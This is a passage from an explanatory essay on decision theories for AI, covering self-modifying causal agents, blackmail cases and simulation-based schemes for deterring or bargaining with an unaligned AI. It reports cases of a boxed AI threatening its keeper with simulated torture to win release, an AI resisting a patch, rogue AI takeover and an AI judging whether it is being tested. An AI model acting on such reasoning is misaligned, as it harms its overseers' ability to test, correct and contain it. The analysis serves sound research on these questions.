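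A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposes the creator's beliefs when writing the code as a natural stopping point for an AI's prior. The program should return whatever its creator would have entered for this input in a giant table of answers, given time to fill one in. This gives the right result for anyone who wants the AI to pay Omega when the coin is tossed after that, and it lets the AI refuse if the creator already knew that the coin had landed tails. The philosopher Christopher Meacham's policy-based theory, published in 2010, goes back much further, to the beliefs an agent ought to have with no evidence. Barnett objects that even if such beliefs weren't arbitrary, Meacham says little about why an agent should act on them now.

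### When several plans are equally good

When several policies tie for best, they can tell an agent what to do only if it knows which one it is following. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical agents that can't communicate. Each can pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1 million, but volunteers get nothing. Each agent cares only about its own money, and none can choose at random. If they all see exactly the same thing, they all do the same thing, so either everyone pays $1 for nothing or nobody volunteers, and any sensible theory tells them not to volunteer.

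Now each agent learns its own serial number, from 1 to 1,000. Causal and evidential agents still never volunteer and get nothing. For agents that choose policies before looking at their numbers, the best plan is for exactly one of them to volunteer, which gives each agent an expected value of about $999,000 before it learns its number. There are 1,000 equally good plans of this kind, one for each number, and the agents all choose the same one because they run the same code. The agent with the chosen number then pays its dollar, for much the same reason that an updateless agent pays Omega.

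Even the best random strategy, in which each agent volunteers with a probability of about 0.7%, does slightly worse, with an average of about $992,000. But the better plan depends on the agents sharing a rule for ties, and FDT doesn't supply one. If each agent had its own rule, and those rules in effect picked numbers at random, there would be about a 37% chance that nobody volunteered. So if two companies both built FDT agents, the agents could still fail to coordinate.

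loops also notes that an agent which already knows its number may not want to *become* an FDT agent, since it might turn out to be the volunteer. Not knowing the number is what makes the policy attractive to everyone.

### Causal theories that choose policies

Barnett thinks one can have most of the benefits of FDT without supposing anything impossible. In policy-based causal decision theory, the agent treats its policy as a physical fact about itself, which causes both its own act and any prediction of that act. It then asks an ordinary causal question:

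EU(a) = Σₒ P(o ∣ do(policy prescribes a)) · U(o)

Here o is an outcome, and the agent picks the act a with the highest score. Like the updateless causal agent in MacDermott and colleagues' models, this agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. It also smokes in the smoking lesion and refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, since no policy affects the lesion or the termites. It doesn't need logical counterfactuals, because supposing that an agent has a different policy from its actual one is false but not contradictory. Schwarz, who defends CDT, wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares didn't similarly have the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A".

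A causalist will object that the policy was already in place when the predictor examined the agent, so the agent can't choose it now. Barnett replies that a policy is only a list of problems with an act for each, so anyone who can choose an act can choose an entry in the list. This is true of the list, but the predictor examined the physical state that leads the agent to act as it does, and on an ordinary view of causation that state is in the past. Policy-based CDT uses causal arrows throughout, yet it treats something that CDT would hold fixed as the agent's choice.

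Another objection is that agents shouldn't always act as if they had followed the best plan from the beginning. In an example Barnett discusses, based on a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent, but people who registered in advance get $100 off. The agent can't remember whether it registered, and thinks there is a probability p that it did. The best complete plan was to register and then join. But the expected gain from joining now is 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50 dollars, so if p is 0.1 the agent would expect to lose $40. Barnett's answer is to treat two policies as different only if they disagree about the present decision. The agent then still accounts for its doubt about having registered, and joins only if p is at least one half.

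An agent that follows the theory still has to ignore some of what it has seen, or it would take both transparent boxes and cheat the driver. Barnett admits that this is counterintuitive but regards it as a virtue in an agent that needs to give others reliable assurances.

Policy-based CDT differs most from FDT when the agent has a twin that it has never affected. FDT cooperates because both agents compute the same function. A policy-based causal agent considers only whether its policy physically influences the twin's. In MacDermott and colleagues' models it doesn't, so the agent defects. Barnett prefers to interpret the case so that the twin uses whatever decision function the agent uses, which favours cooperation. That interpretation is reasonable for two copies of one program, since the same process produced both. It is harder to defend when different people independently wrote two programs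 that happen to reason alike.

Schwarz would rather leave CDT as it is and change what the agent wants. If each twin cares about the other's prison sentence as much as its own, staying silent is the dominant act. A blackmail victim proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in should refuse under CDT. Such an agent would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz doesn't mind, because he thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. That claim is more plausible for people than for programs that others can copy and run in advance.

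## Whether a causal AI would rewrite itself into something else

An AI that others can copy and run in advance may also be able to edit its own code. A causal agent that expects to meet predictors has a reason to change its decision rule, because that rule is one of the causes of their predictions. If a capable AI would fix itself in this way, it might not matter much which theory it started with. Soares and Fallenstein raise the objection to their own research that an intelligent system could find and correct the faults in its decision-making, so its programmers wouldn't have to. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft article on an explanatory wiki, mentions the view that no sufficiently advanced AI would keep using causal decision theory for more than 500 milliseconds.

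Both sources nevertheless conclude that a causal agent would correct only part of the problem. The part it would correct depends on when others get their information about the agent.

### The seven o'clock rule

In Arbital's example, a causal agent gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7am and may face Newcomb's problem at 9am. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and will scan the agent at 8am. Because the scan comes after 7am, the code the agent adopts at 7am will cause the prediction. Becoming a one-boxer is worth $990,000 on average, and remaining a two-boxer is worth $11,000. CDT therefore recommends the rewrite, and the agent would pay up to $979,000 for it.

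Now suppose the predictor scanned the agent at 6am. The rewrite can't change that prediction and would only cost the agent the extra $1,000, so a CDT agent would decide against it.

The 6am predictor may have as much information as the 8am one. It can work out that the agent will rewrite itself at 7am, what the new code will be, and what that code will do at 9am. The only difference is that the rewrite causally affects the 8am prediction. A predictor that waits until noon to run a backup of the agent made at 6am also counts as early, because the rewrite had no effect on the backup. The rewrite also can't affect a prediction based on who built the agent. In Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem, changing a person's decision theory helps only if it affects something the predictor measures, such as eye movements or neural activity.

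Researchers call the rewritten agent "Son of CDT". It takes one box if the prediction was based on its code after 7am, and both boxes if the prediction was based on earlier code. The original agent doesn't need to know which problems it will face, because it can adopt a general rule. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* calls such a rule a "meta-commitment" to always act as you would have wanted to commit yourself to act, had you known about the problem when you made the commitment.

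The successor may not know when the predictor scanned it. Let s be the probability that the scan came after 7am. A policy of one-boxing in such cases gains $979,000 if the scan came after 7am and loses $1,000 if it came before, so the policy has a positive expected gain when 979,000s > 1,000(1 − s), or s is above about 0.001. An agent that rewrote itself early in its life would therefore one-box in nearly every case where it was unsure.

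### Copies made before and after

The same rule applies to copies. Soares and Fallenstein use a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. The agent can rewrite itself at time 1. Someone copies it at time 2, each copy can rewrite itself at time 3, and the copies play the game at time 4.

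At time 1, a rewrite will affect both players. If the agent becomes something that cooperates with its copy, it will get 2 instead of 1, so CDT recommends the change. If it misses that chance, it won't make the change at time 3. Its goals are the same then, but neither copy can affect the other, so CDT gives neither a reason to become a cooperator.

A clone made at 6am might rewrite itself at 7am into the same program as the original. The two would then behave identically in every situation, but each would still defect against the other.

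A causal agent sees no value in becoming something that would cooperate with distant agents it has no causal contact with, because no rewrite can affect what they do. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the successor it builds acts as if it controls only things that both correlate with its choices and lie causally downstream of its creation. Any agents the successor builds will keep that creation date as their cut-off, so later rounds of self-improvement won't lead to cooperation with the distant agents either.

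### Neither evidential nor updateless

The successor often acts like an evidential agent, but for different reasons. In a thought experiment by Yudkowsky, retold by Yudkowsky and Soares, someone offers a causal agent two binding commitments. One would take effect before the prediction in Newcomb's problem and make the agent take a single box. The other would take effect before the cancer spreads in the smoking lesion problem and make the agent give up smoking. The agent accepts the first because it makes getting the million much more likely, and refuses the second because it wouldn't improve its health. A causal agent choosing its own successor would make the same distinction.

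The table assumes that the agents in the twin dilemmas don't already know their own tendencies, and that the predictor in the last row is as reliable as in the original termite problem.

| Problem | Unmodified CDT | Son of CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, scanned after the rewrite | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Newcomb, scanned before the rewrite | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box | One box |
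| Transparent boxes, both full, scanned after | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Twin copied after the rewrite | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Twin copied before the rewrite | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Termite letter | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

The causal AI's successor differs from an updateless agent only when the relevant information or copy dates from before the rewrite. It also scores policies using the beliefs its parent held at the time of the rewrite, so if the parent already knew that Omega's coin had landed tails, the successor won't pay the $100.

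The cut-off can lead to large losses, because anyone who has the original code can still exploit the successor. Soares and Fallenstein show this with their Retro Blackmail problem. A researcher steals the original code of a wealthy AI that trades on the stock market. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the AI would pay. The AI has a chance to rewrite itself after the theft but before the researcher decides.

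If the AI would use this chance to become an agent that never pays, the researcher could predict this from the stolen code and wouldn't release the virus. But a causal AI believes it can't influence that prediction. It reasons that if the virus is coming anyway, refusing will cost $150 million and paying only $100 million, so the patch would make it $50 million worse off. If it is sure that the researcher expects payment, it will even spend $49 million to avoid the patch. It then loses $149 million, while an agent that accepted the patch would have lost nothing.

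A causal AI wouldn't rewrite itself to fix this weakness before the theft either, because the researcher will reason about a separate instance started from the original code, and the AI doesn't believe its own choice can affect that instance's choice. If the researcher were going to inspect the AI's current code before acting, the rewrite would deter the attack, and CDT would recommend it.

That exception also shows that the seven o'clock rule doesn't hold in every environment. A causal agent picks whichever successor has the best effects, including effects on people who read the successor's code. If an important trading partner dealt only with programs that cooperate with *all* their copies, a causal agent might turn itself into such a program, although it would see cooperating with its older copies as a pure loss. It would also adopt a very foolish rule if someone paid it enough to do so.

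### What might prevent the rewrite, or replace it

A causal agent may be unable to rewrite itself. It may run on fixed weights that it can't edit, or its operators may forbid changes and restore the old version if they find any. It may also fail to foresee the problem that a rewrite would solve. Yudkowsky and Soares object to relying on commitments partly because commitments take foresight and can use up resources.

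Even a successful rewrite helps the agent only if it changes what others do. In Newcomb's problem, the agent gives up $1,000 for a higher chance of $1,000,000, so the rewrite is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than 0.1 percentage points. In Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating loses the agent one point and the other player's cooperation gains it two, so becoming a cooperator is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that the other player cooperates by more than 50 percentage points. The rewrite therefore makes sense in Newcomb's problem even if the predictor can barely detect it, but in the dilemma the other player has to be able to check the new code fairly reliably. A stranger who sees only the agent's announcement that it has changed has little reason to believe it.

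Sjölander proves that, under two assumptions, imposing CDT on a population does at least as well as imposing any other theory under which everybody acts alike. The assumptions are that everyone's relevant beliefs are accurate and that a decision theory affects people's fortunes only through the acts it leads to. This helps to show when a causal agent has nothing to gain from changing its decision theory. It needs a successor with a different theory only when others respond to how it decides, as well as to what it does.

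An agent that can't edit itself might still use outside means to commit itself to one-boxing. Arbital describes a causal agent that hires an armed assistant, for $100 or even $100,000, to shoot it if it takes both boxes. This works if the predictor takes the assistant into account. But once the prediction is fixed, the agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away. A deposit that the agent forfeits if it two-boxes has the same weakness. It works only if the deposit is larger than $1,000 and the agent can't get it back and still take both boxes.

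Making up its mind in advance protects a causal agent less than rewriting itself does. Neal points out that thinking before the prediction can causally influence the prediction, so a proper Newcomb problem has to leave plenty of time to think afterwards. An unmodified causal agent can use that time to change its mind, and a good predictor will expect it to.

Reputation can achieve much of what a rewrite would. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* repeats the standard observation that players do better in the prisoner's dilemma when they can coordinate or expect to play again. Suppose each round has a probability c of being followed by another, and the other player cooperates until the agent first defects, then always defects. With the payoffs above, the expected total is 2/(1 − c) from always cooperating and 3 + c/(1 − c) from always defecting. Cooperation is at least as good when c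 is one half or more. An ordinary causal agent would then cooperate because defecting now causes losses later.

Reputation stops sustaining cooperation when both players know which round is the last. A causal agent will defect in the last round, so it has no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Reputation also can't help an agent that nobody can recognise or that will never meet the other party again. Neal excludes concern for future episodes from the definition of Newcomb's problem, which probably means that nobody can take part twice. Many practical dealings can be repeated, and in those a causal agent may behave well without changing itself.

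### What the other agents would change

Evidential agents also have reasons to rewrite themselves, though not for the ordinary Newcomb problem. New information can make them abandon a policy they would have committed to beforehand. For example, they would commit to refusing the termite letter's demand before receiving it, but pay once it arrives. Soares and Fallenstein describe a costlier version, in which a trading AI sees a 0.4% chance of a $150 million scandal and the letter asks for $100 million. Before any letter comes, an evidential AI would pay up to $99.6 million to become an agent that refuses.

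A causal AI would not necessarily turn itself into an updateless agent. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* considers a case in which Alice and Bob each choose a program to play on their behalf. Each program can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice and Bob can each choose either a program that always defects or an updateless evidential program, and neither can see the other's choice. If both choose the updateless program, the two programs will almost certainly act alike. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will choose the updateless program, and she doesn't regard her own choice as evidence about his.

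If Alice chooses the updateless program, it will calculate that cooperating is worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 and that defecting is worth about nothing, so it will cooperate. But Alice expects $5 from Bob's side whichever program she picks, so she chooses the one that defects and saves the $1 that cooperating would cost. Finnveden concludes that an evidential agent's successor would cooperate based on its parent's correlations with others at the time of the rewrite, not its own new ones. If both sides could see the chosen programs, the updateless one would be a much better choice.

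An evidential agent would therefore choose a different successor than a causal agent would. If its rewrite is good evidence about what an older copy will do, it would choose a successor that cooperates with that copy. That successor might also look for more evidence about which agents its parent was correlated with, and change whom it helps accordingly.

An updateless agent has the least reason to rewrite itself. It already follows the policy that its prior ranks highest, and if other people respond only to what its policy prescribes, no rewrite can rank higher. It would still want faster hardware, fewer bugs and better methods for working out what depends on its output. A property is called "tiling" if it persists as an agent modifies itself or builds successors. Demski's *Understanding Trust* sketches basic tiling results for several versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), aiming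 to ensure that an AI won't want to remove its own safeguards.

Stability has a drawback, since an updateless agent that starts with a poor prior will see no reason to replace it. Stability is also weak evidence that a theory is right. Arbital points out that a rule of always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet would recommend keeping itself, because "Alphabetical Decision Theory" comes before "Causal" and "Logical". Some causalists don't accept stability as a test of a decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce think it is rational to drop CDT for future problems but keep it for those already under way.

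### What an observer would see

An agent that began with causal decision theory and could edit itself would probably do so early, before the first scan it expected. It would want others to know about the change, so it might publish its new code or invite inspection. An agent that couldn't edit itself would look for deposits, contracts and repeat customers instead.

After the rewrite, the agent would care about dates in a way that evidential and updateless agents don't. In Newcomb's problem, its choice would depend on which version of its code the predictor had used and when the predictor obtained it. It would cooperate with a copy of itself made after the rewrite but defect against one made before, even if the two copies behaved identically. If its developer had released the original weights, anyone who kept them could keep exploiting the agent, and it might resist a patch meant to stop them.

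We therefore learn little about which theory such an agent started with by seeing it take one box. A better test is to base the prediction on a snapshot from before the agent could modify itself, and to tell the agent this. An evidential or updateless agent would still take one box, while the successor of a causal agent would normally take both. The termite letter then distinguishes evidential agents from updateless ones, since an evidential agent that hasn't rewritten itself pays and an updateless agent refuses.

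## What an AI does when it might be inside a simulation

If a predictor forecasts an AI's choice by running its code in a good enough simulation of the situation, the AI can't tell whether it is making the real choice or is part of the forecast. It then has self-locating uncertainty, meaning that it doesn't know which instance of itself it is, even if it knows how many exist and what each is for. This uncertainty changes what a causal agent does in Newcomb's problem. Several people have also proposed using it to influence an AI that nobody could otherwise control.

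### Why an AI has special grounds for doubt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the simulation argument in 2003. If advanced civilizations run many detailed simulations of people like us, then simulated people far outnumber unsimulated people, and anyone who can't tell which they are should think they are probably simulated. So either few civilizations become that advanced, or those that do run few such simulations, or we are probably living in one. In *A Stranger Priority*, Carlsmith (2022) defends a version in which either simulated beings of the relevant kinds don't greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, or we are simulated. Carlsmith thinks the argument is stronger when it doesn't rest on estimates of how much computing power advanced civilizations will have.

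People can only guess how many simulations there are, but an AI has a more ordinary reason to wonder whether it is in one. Its developers can run it thousands of times in invented situations to see how it behaves before they rely on it. Rolf Nelson writes, in a series of blog posts that includes *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), that such an AI might suspect that its camera is showing it an artificial scene, that its user is another program, or that the encyclopedia articles it has read describe countries that don't exist.

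If developers stage a scenario 99 times for each time it really happens, an instance that can't tell the difference should be 99% confident that it is in a test. The inference fails if the AI can recognise tests, because an instance that sees none of the usual signs of a test then has good evidence that its situation is real, however many tests the developers have run.

### One-boxing without giving up CDT

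Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs one perfect simulation of the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulated instance takes only that box. Both instances want the real agent to get as much money as possible. Let s be the probability the agent assigns to being the simulated instance.

A causal agent holds the other instance's choice fixed. If it is the simulated instance, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box, and the real agent gets that money whatever it does. If it is the real instance, taking both boxes gains $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better when

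1,000,000s > 1,000(1 − s)

which means when s is greater than 1/1001. With one simulated and one real instance, a credence of one half makes one-boxing better by $499,500. The agent doesn't think it can influence the past. It thinks that the predictor may not have filled the box yet.

The result depends on how the predictor uses its simulations. Suppose it runs three and predicts whatever the majority choose. A simulated instance's choice then matters only if the other two simulated instances disagree. The agent has a ¾ chance of being simulated, so it takes one box only if it thinks the chance that the other two disagree is more than 1 in 3,000. A deterministic program that knows its copies always choose alike assigns this a probability of zero, so it takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty.

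Doubt about whether it is in a simulation doesn't protect a causal agent from the Adversarial Offer either. Suppose the seller predicts by perfect simulation, and the buyer is certain that it will refuse both boxes. If it is the simulated buyer, choosing a box costs nothing, because the real buyer will refuse anyway. If it is the real buyer, both boxes hold $3 and it can gain $2 by buying one. Under CDT it should therefore buy, so it can't settle on refusing.

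Carlsmith, who rejects causal decision theory (CDT), argues that simulations can't save the theory. One of his four reasons is that some agents care only about their own instance. Suppose the predictor will delete the simulated instance as soon as it has chosen, so that neither choice benefits that instance. The real instance still gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. If a selfish causal agent assigns probability s to being simulated, it values two-boxing at 1,000(1 − s) dollars more than one-boxing, so it takes both boxes unless it is certain that it is simulated.

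The twin prisoner's dilemma raises a similar problem. If each twin wants money only for itself, a causal agent keeps the $1,000 whichever twin it turns out to be. The twins may also know who they are, for example because one has a blue hat and the other a red one, and still choose alike. Carlsmith's third reason is that a predictor might base its prediction on the agent's genes, or on watching many similar people, without creating anything the agent could mistake itself for.

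The last reason is that one-boxing can be persuasive without any thought of simulations. Carlsmith imagines practising Newcomb's problem with play money as often as one likes, and always finding the opaque box full after one-boxing and empty after two-boxing. Someone who then faced the real boxes would expect the pattern to continue.

A causalist can answer the point about selfishness by saying that a selfish agent should two-box. The point also doesn't apply to an AI whose goal is some state of the world, such as a large number of paperclips, because it doesn't matter to such an AI which instance brings that about. Predictors that don't simulate are a more serious problem. A predictor with a program's source code might prove what the program will do without running it, and a causal program that knew this would still take both boxes.

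### From deterrence to bargains

Nelson wanted to use the same doubt to deter a rogue AI. People would promise that, if they ever built a friendly AI, they would have it run copies of the rogue AIs that might have taken over instead. Each copy would get the observations the real one would have had. The friendly AI would shut down copies that harmed people and reward those that spared them. A rogue AI that had read of the promise and took over the real world couldn't be sure it wasn't one of the copies.

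In Nelson's example, the AI maximises its own reward signal. Taking over without regard for people is worth 1 to it in the real world and 0 in a simulation, where the friendly AI cuts off its reward. Taking over but leaving people free is worth 0.999 in both. If the AI assigns probability p to being in a simulation, disregarding people has an expected value of 1 − p, so leaving them free is better when p is greater than 0.001. The threshold is this low because leaving people free reduces the AI's real-world reward by only 0.001.

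Nelson thought the plan would probably fail but might be worth trying given the stakes. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations. Its programmers might have built in the belief that its world is real. It might also have goals that refer only to things outside any simulation. Nelson also listed the possibility that an AI using something like EDT might create many simulated copies of itself. Nelson doesn't explain why, but presumably the AI would be managing the news. If it resolves to run 999 well-rewarded copies of itself in its present situation, its resolution is evidence that it is already one of them. A causal agent sees no such benefit, since copies it makes later can't change which instance it is now.

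A similar argument had already appeared in philosophy. In a 2004 paper by Adam Elga, Dr Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should surrender because he can't tell whether he is the duplicate. Nelson notes that Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong put a human in the same position. In the version *The Hour I First Believed* retells, an AI locked in a box tells its keeper that five minutes ago it made a million conscious simulations of him, all now hearing the same message, and that it will torture them unless they let it out. The keeper's chance of being the original is then about one in a million. If a causal keeper believes the AI, he weighs the risk of torture against the harm of releasing it, and he gives in unless he considers the release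 more than a million times worse than his own torture. The AI can raise that figure by running more copies. An evidential keeper who weighs his own pain the same way also gives in.

An updateless keeper refuses this threat as he would any other blackmail, since an AI that can simulate him accurately has no reason to threaten someone who won't give in. This policy protects him only from an AI that threatens in order to get something, because one that wants to torture copies of him will do so anyway. The threat also requires the AI to know the keeper's mind in great detail. People who want to put a rogue AI in the keeper's position have an easier task, because they can copy its code.

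Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* briefly discusses using an AI's doubts about whether it is in a simulation to influence its behaviour, which he calls "anthropic capture". *Message to Any Future AI*, which is written for an AI to read, argues that its reader is probably in a simulation that tests the reader's benevolence and has an unknown number of levels. If so, an AI that escaped from one level would still have reason to behave well on the next.

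### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi (2024) proposes a more generous offer in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If humanity eventually builds an aligned superintelligence and settles much of the universe, it would use a small part of its resources to simulate societies on the verge of building advanced AI and watch the AIs that took over. An AI would receive ten real planets if it prevented the creation of dangerous rivals, left people alive and free, and rewrote itself so that it could never harm them. An AI that harmed people would get at most a server to run on.

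A paperclip maximiser that accepts the deal gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is simulated. Let s be its credence that it is simulated. If it considers only the effects of its own instance's choice, accepting is better when 10s > 1 − s, which means s is above 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi expects s to be higher than that, because a successful civilization that keeps the promise would create more simulated cases than real ones.

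The AI has to rewrite itself before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, and it loses the planets if it starts testing first. Without this condition, a causal or evidential AI would see no further reason to leave Earth alone once it knew that its world was real. An updateless AI that judged the bargain worthwhile from its prior would keep to it without a rewrite.

Soares, who helped develop FDT, argues against hopes of this kind in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. An FDT agent doesn't cooperate out of goodwill. If a predictor fills the opaque box regardless of what it expects the agent to do, the agent takes both boxes. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser will spare people only if doing so gets it more paperclips.

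Soares also considers people who have such an AI locked up and offer to release it in return for half the universe. Their decision has to depend on whether the AI would keep its promise. If they can't read its mind well enough to tell, they will release a treacherous AI as readily as an honest one, and the treacherous one will end up with twice as many paperclips. People who could check the promise could probably build an aligned AI instead. Matolcsi's plan avoids this problem because the simulators reward the AI only after they have seen what it does and superintelligent advisers have checked its new code.

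Matolcsi quotes three further objections from Soares's comments on the idea. The first is that a 20% chance of success doesn't mean humanity succeeds in 20% of the quantum branches that start from here, because the outcome may already be nearly settled. If success requires 75 coincidences, each with even odds, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² succeeds, and the survivors could hardly secure a single star for humans in the other branches. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are so bad, and sees no reason to count only branches that start from today instead of 200 years ago. The choice of starting date is the familiar question of how far back an agent's prior should go.

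Soares's second objection is that the survivors wouldn't know what the AIs in other branches wanted, since paperclips are just one possibility. Matolcsi replies that simulators don't need to know, because they can see what each simulated AI wants and reward it accordingly. That works if the simulated AIs have roughly the same mixture of goals as real ones. If one in a thousand real AIs wants paperclips and the same is true of simulated AIs, a paperclip maximiser is as likely to be simulated as any other AI. If the simulators guess the mixture badly, an AI with an unusual goal can conclude that it is probably real.

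The last objection is that the winners might prefer to use the planets for something else. Matolcsi answers that a few people could fund the scheme, and he publicly promises to be one of them.

### Would the simulators keep their promise?

The AI has reason to keep its side of the bargain only if it expects the simulators to run the simulations and hand over the planets. A civilization that follows CDT has no reason to do either once it has won, because the simulations use resources and can't save anyone in a world where humans lost. An AI that foresaw this would ignore the offer. People who follow CDT today could still have reason to make the promise, because an AI might later read it, but they would need to bind their successors to keep it.

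An evidential civilization's reason to keep its promise depends on whether the worlds where humans lost exist. If they are only possibilities that didn't come true, keeping the promise is no better than giving Omega $100 after the coin lands tails, because the civilization already knows that it won. If they are real places, such as other quantum branches, keeping the promise is evidence that similar civilizations also keep theirs, and that AIs elsewhere have predicted this and spared people. The civilization might then keep its promise if it cares about those people and thinks the correlation is strong enough.

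An updateless civilization keeps the promise if the policy looks good from a prior that leaves open who won, which still depends on the civilization's values. Matolcsi admits that the trade is bad for total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, because it gives away ten planets for every one saved. It appeals to people who care especially about the survival of those now alive. Matolcsi regards the scheme as basically a form of acausal trade, though such trade doesn't have to involve simulations.

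### One bargain under several theories

Even if an AI trusts the simulators, whether it spares humans depends on how it combines a decision theory with a rule for self-locating belief. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, the AI wins and exists as a single real instance. In the other, humans win and run 100 simulations of the AI, which it can't distinguish from reality. If the AI spares humans in the world where it wins, it loses 0.001 units of utility. In the world where humans win, each simulated instance that spares them earns 0.000001, for a total of 0.0001 if all 100 do. For now, the AI cares about the total and not about which instance earns it.

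An updateless agent compares the two policies using its prior. It gains 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 and loses 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 by sparing humans, so it does not spare them.

Agents that update must first decide how likely they are to be simulated, and philosophers have two main rules for this. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the agent's credence in each world is proportional to that world's prior probability times the number of instances in it that the agent might be. The weights here are 0.5 × 1 and 0.5 × 100, so the agent is about 99% sure that it is simulated. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), in the simple form used here, each world keeps its prior probability, which the agent divides equally among the instances in that world, so the agent is 50% sure that it is simulated.

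A causal agent that uses SIA counts only the reward that its own instance causes. The gain is 50 × 0.000001 = 0.00005 and the loss is 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005, the same as for the updateless agent. (Dividing both by the total weight, 50.5, would turn the weights into probabilities without changing the choice.) The large number of instances makes the agent more confident that it is simulated, but each instance causes only a hundredth of the reward, so the two effects cancel.

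An evidential agent with the same credences reasons that if it spares humans, all the other simulated instances will too. It therefore counts the whole reward, for a gain of 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005. This is ten times what it gives up by sparing them, so it accepts a bargain that loses 0.00045 on average under the prior. Its mistake is to use the number of instances twice, once to raise its credence in the simulated world and once to add up the reward there.

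SSA removes the evidential agent's double counting, because the 100 instances no longer make their world more likely. The agent's gain falls to 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005, and it refuses. But SSA makes a causal agent undercount the reward, because it counts only a hundredth of it and no longer has the higher credence to make up for that.

| Agent | Gain from sparing humans | Cost | Choice | Smallest total reward it would accept |
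|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDT | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | Refuses | Just over 0.001 |
| CDT with SIA | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | Refuses | Just over 0.001 |
| CDT with SSA | 0.0000005 | 0.0005 | Refuses | Just over 0.1 |
| EDT with SIA | 0.005 | 0.0005 | Accepts | Just over 0.00001 |
| EDT with SSA | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | Refuses | Just over 0.001 |

Simulators could exploit an evidential agent that uses SIA by spreading the same reward over more instances. With 10,000 simulations, it would accept a total reward of just over 0.0000001, a ten-thousandth of what an updateless agent would require. A causal agent that uses SSA requires a larger total reward to influence as the number of simulations grows.

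The match between UDT and CDT with SIA depends on how the simulators give the reward. Suppose they give the 0.0001 only if all 100 instances spare humans. A causal instance that expects the other 99 to do so thinks its own choice secures the whole reward. Its gain is then also 0.005, so it accepts the bad bargain. If it expects any of the others to refuse, it thinks sparing humans would gain it nothing.

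These results don't show which rule for self-locating belief is correct. Carlsmith argues that SIA is better than SSA, although SIA has a well-known awkward consequence. A "presumptuous philosopher" who uses it can become almost certain, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe contains enormous numbers of observers. Carlsmith thinks we should consider accepting this consequence. An evidentialist who accepts it needs another way to avoid the double counting.

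If the AI values only what its own instance gets, an evidential agent no longer counts the rewards to the other 99 instances, so it calculates the same gain as a causal agent. When each simulated instance still gets 0.000001, that gain is 0.00005 under SIA and 0.0000005 under SSA, and both agents refuse. If the simulators instead give each instance 0.0001, both agents accept under SIA, with a gain of 0.005, and refuse under SSA, with a gain of 0.00005. At this higher reward, the selfish AI's choice depends on its rule for self-locating belief, whether it follows CDT or EDT.

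An updateless agent chooses a policy before it knows which instance it will be, so "only my own reward" is ambiguous for it. A designer would have to specify whether the agent adds up the rewards of all the instances in a world, which gives the same figures as SIA, or averages them, which gives the same figures as SSA.

### Helping now or later

Counting copies and assigning credences sometimes lead to the same answer. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, considers an altruist choosing between helping those alive now and trying to improve the far future. If the altruist is in a simulation, the far future will probably never arrive, because simulating it would take too much computing power. Help given now still works as long as the simulation lasts a few decades.

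Tomasik's simple example has one real Earth and three simulated ones. The future of a civilization like ours contains, on average, 6.5 times as much conscious experience as Earth does in the near term. Let T be how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience, and let D be a discount for how hard the future is to influence. Tomasik first uses CDT with SSA. The altruist has a ¼ chance of being on the real Earth, so the value of helping the future, divided by the value of helping now, is

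¼ × 6.5 × T × D ≈ 1.6TD

Tomasik then drops probabilities and has the altruist choose for all four copies at once. All four succeed if they help now, but only the copy on the real Earth can succeed if they try to help the future. The ratio is again 6.5TD/4. The two methods agree because all four Earths exist together and each copy helps only its own. In the bargain, by contrast, the number of instances varied between possible worlds, and an evidential agent counted the reward to all of them.

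The ratio has a limit, however large the future is, because a civilization with more computing power can also run more simulations of planets like ours, which makes it less likely that we are on a real one. For a very large future, the ratio is roughly TD/F, where F is the share of advanced civilizations' conscious computation that goes into detailed simulations of such planets. Tomasik sets D at 0.001. If T were 1 and F were one in a million, helping the future would be 1,000 times as valuable as helping now. Tomasik's rough estimate also favours the far future, by several orders of magnitude. An AI that expects a test to end soon after its decision faces a similar choice between quick results and distant ones.

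### Systems that only predict

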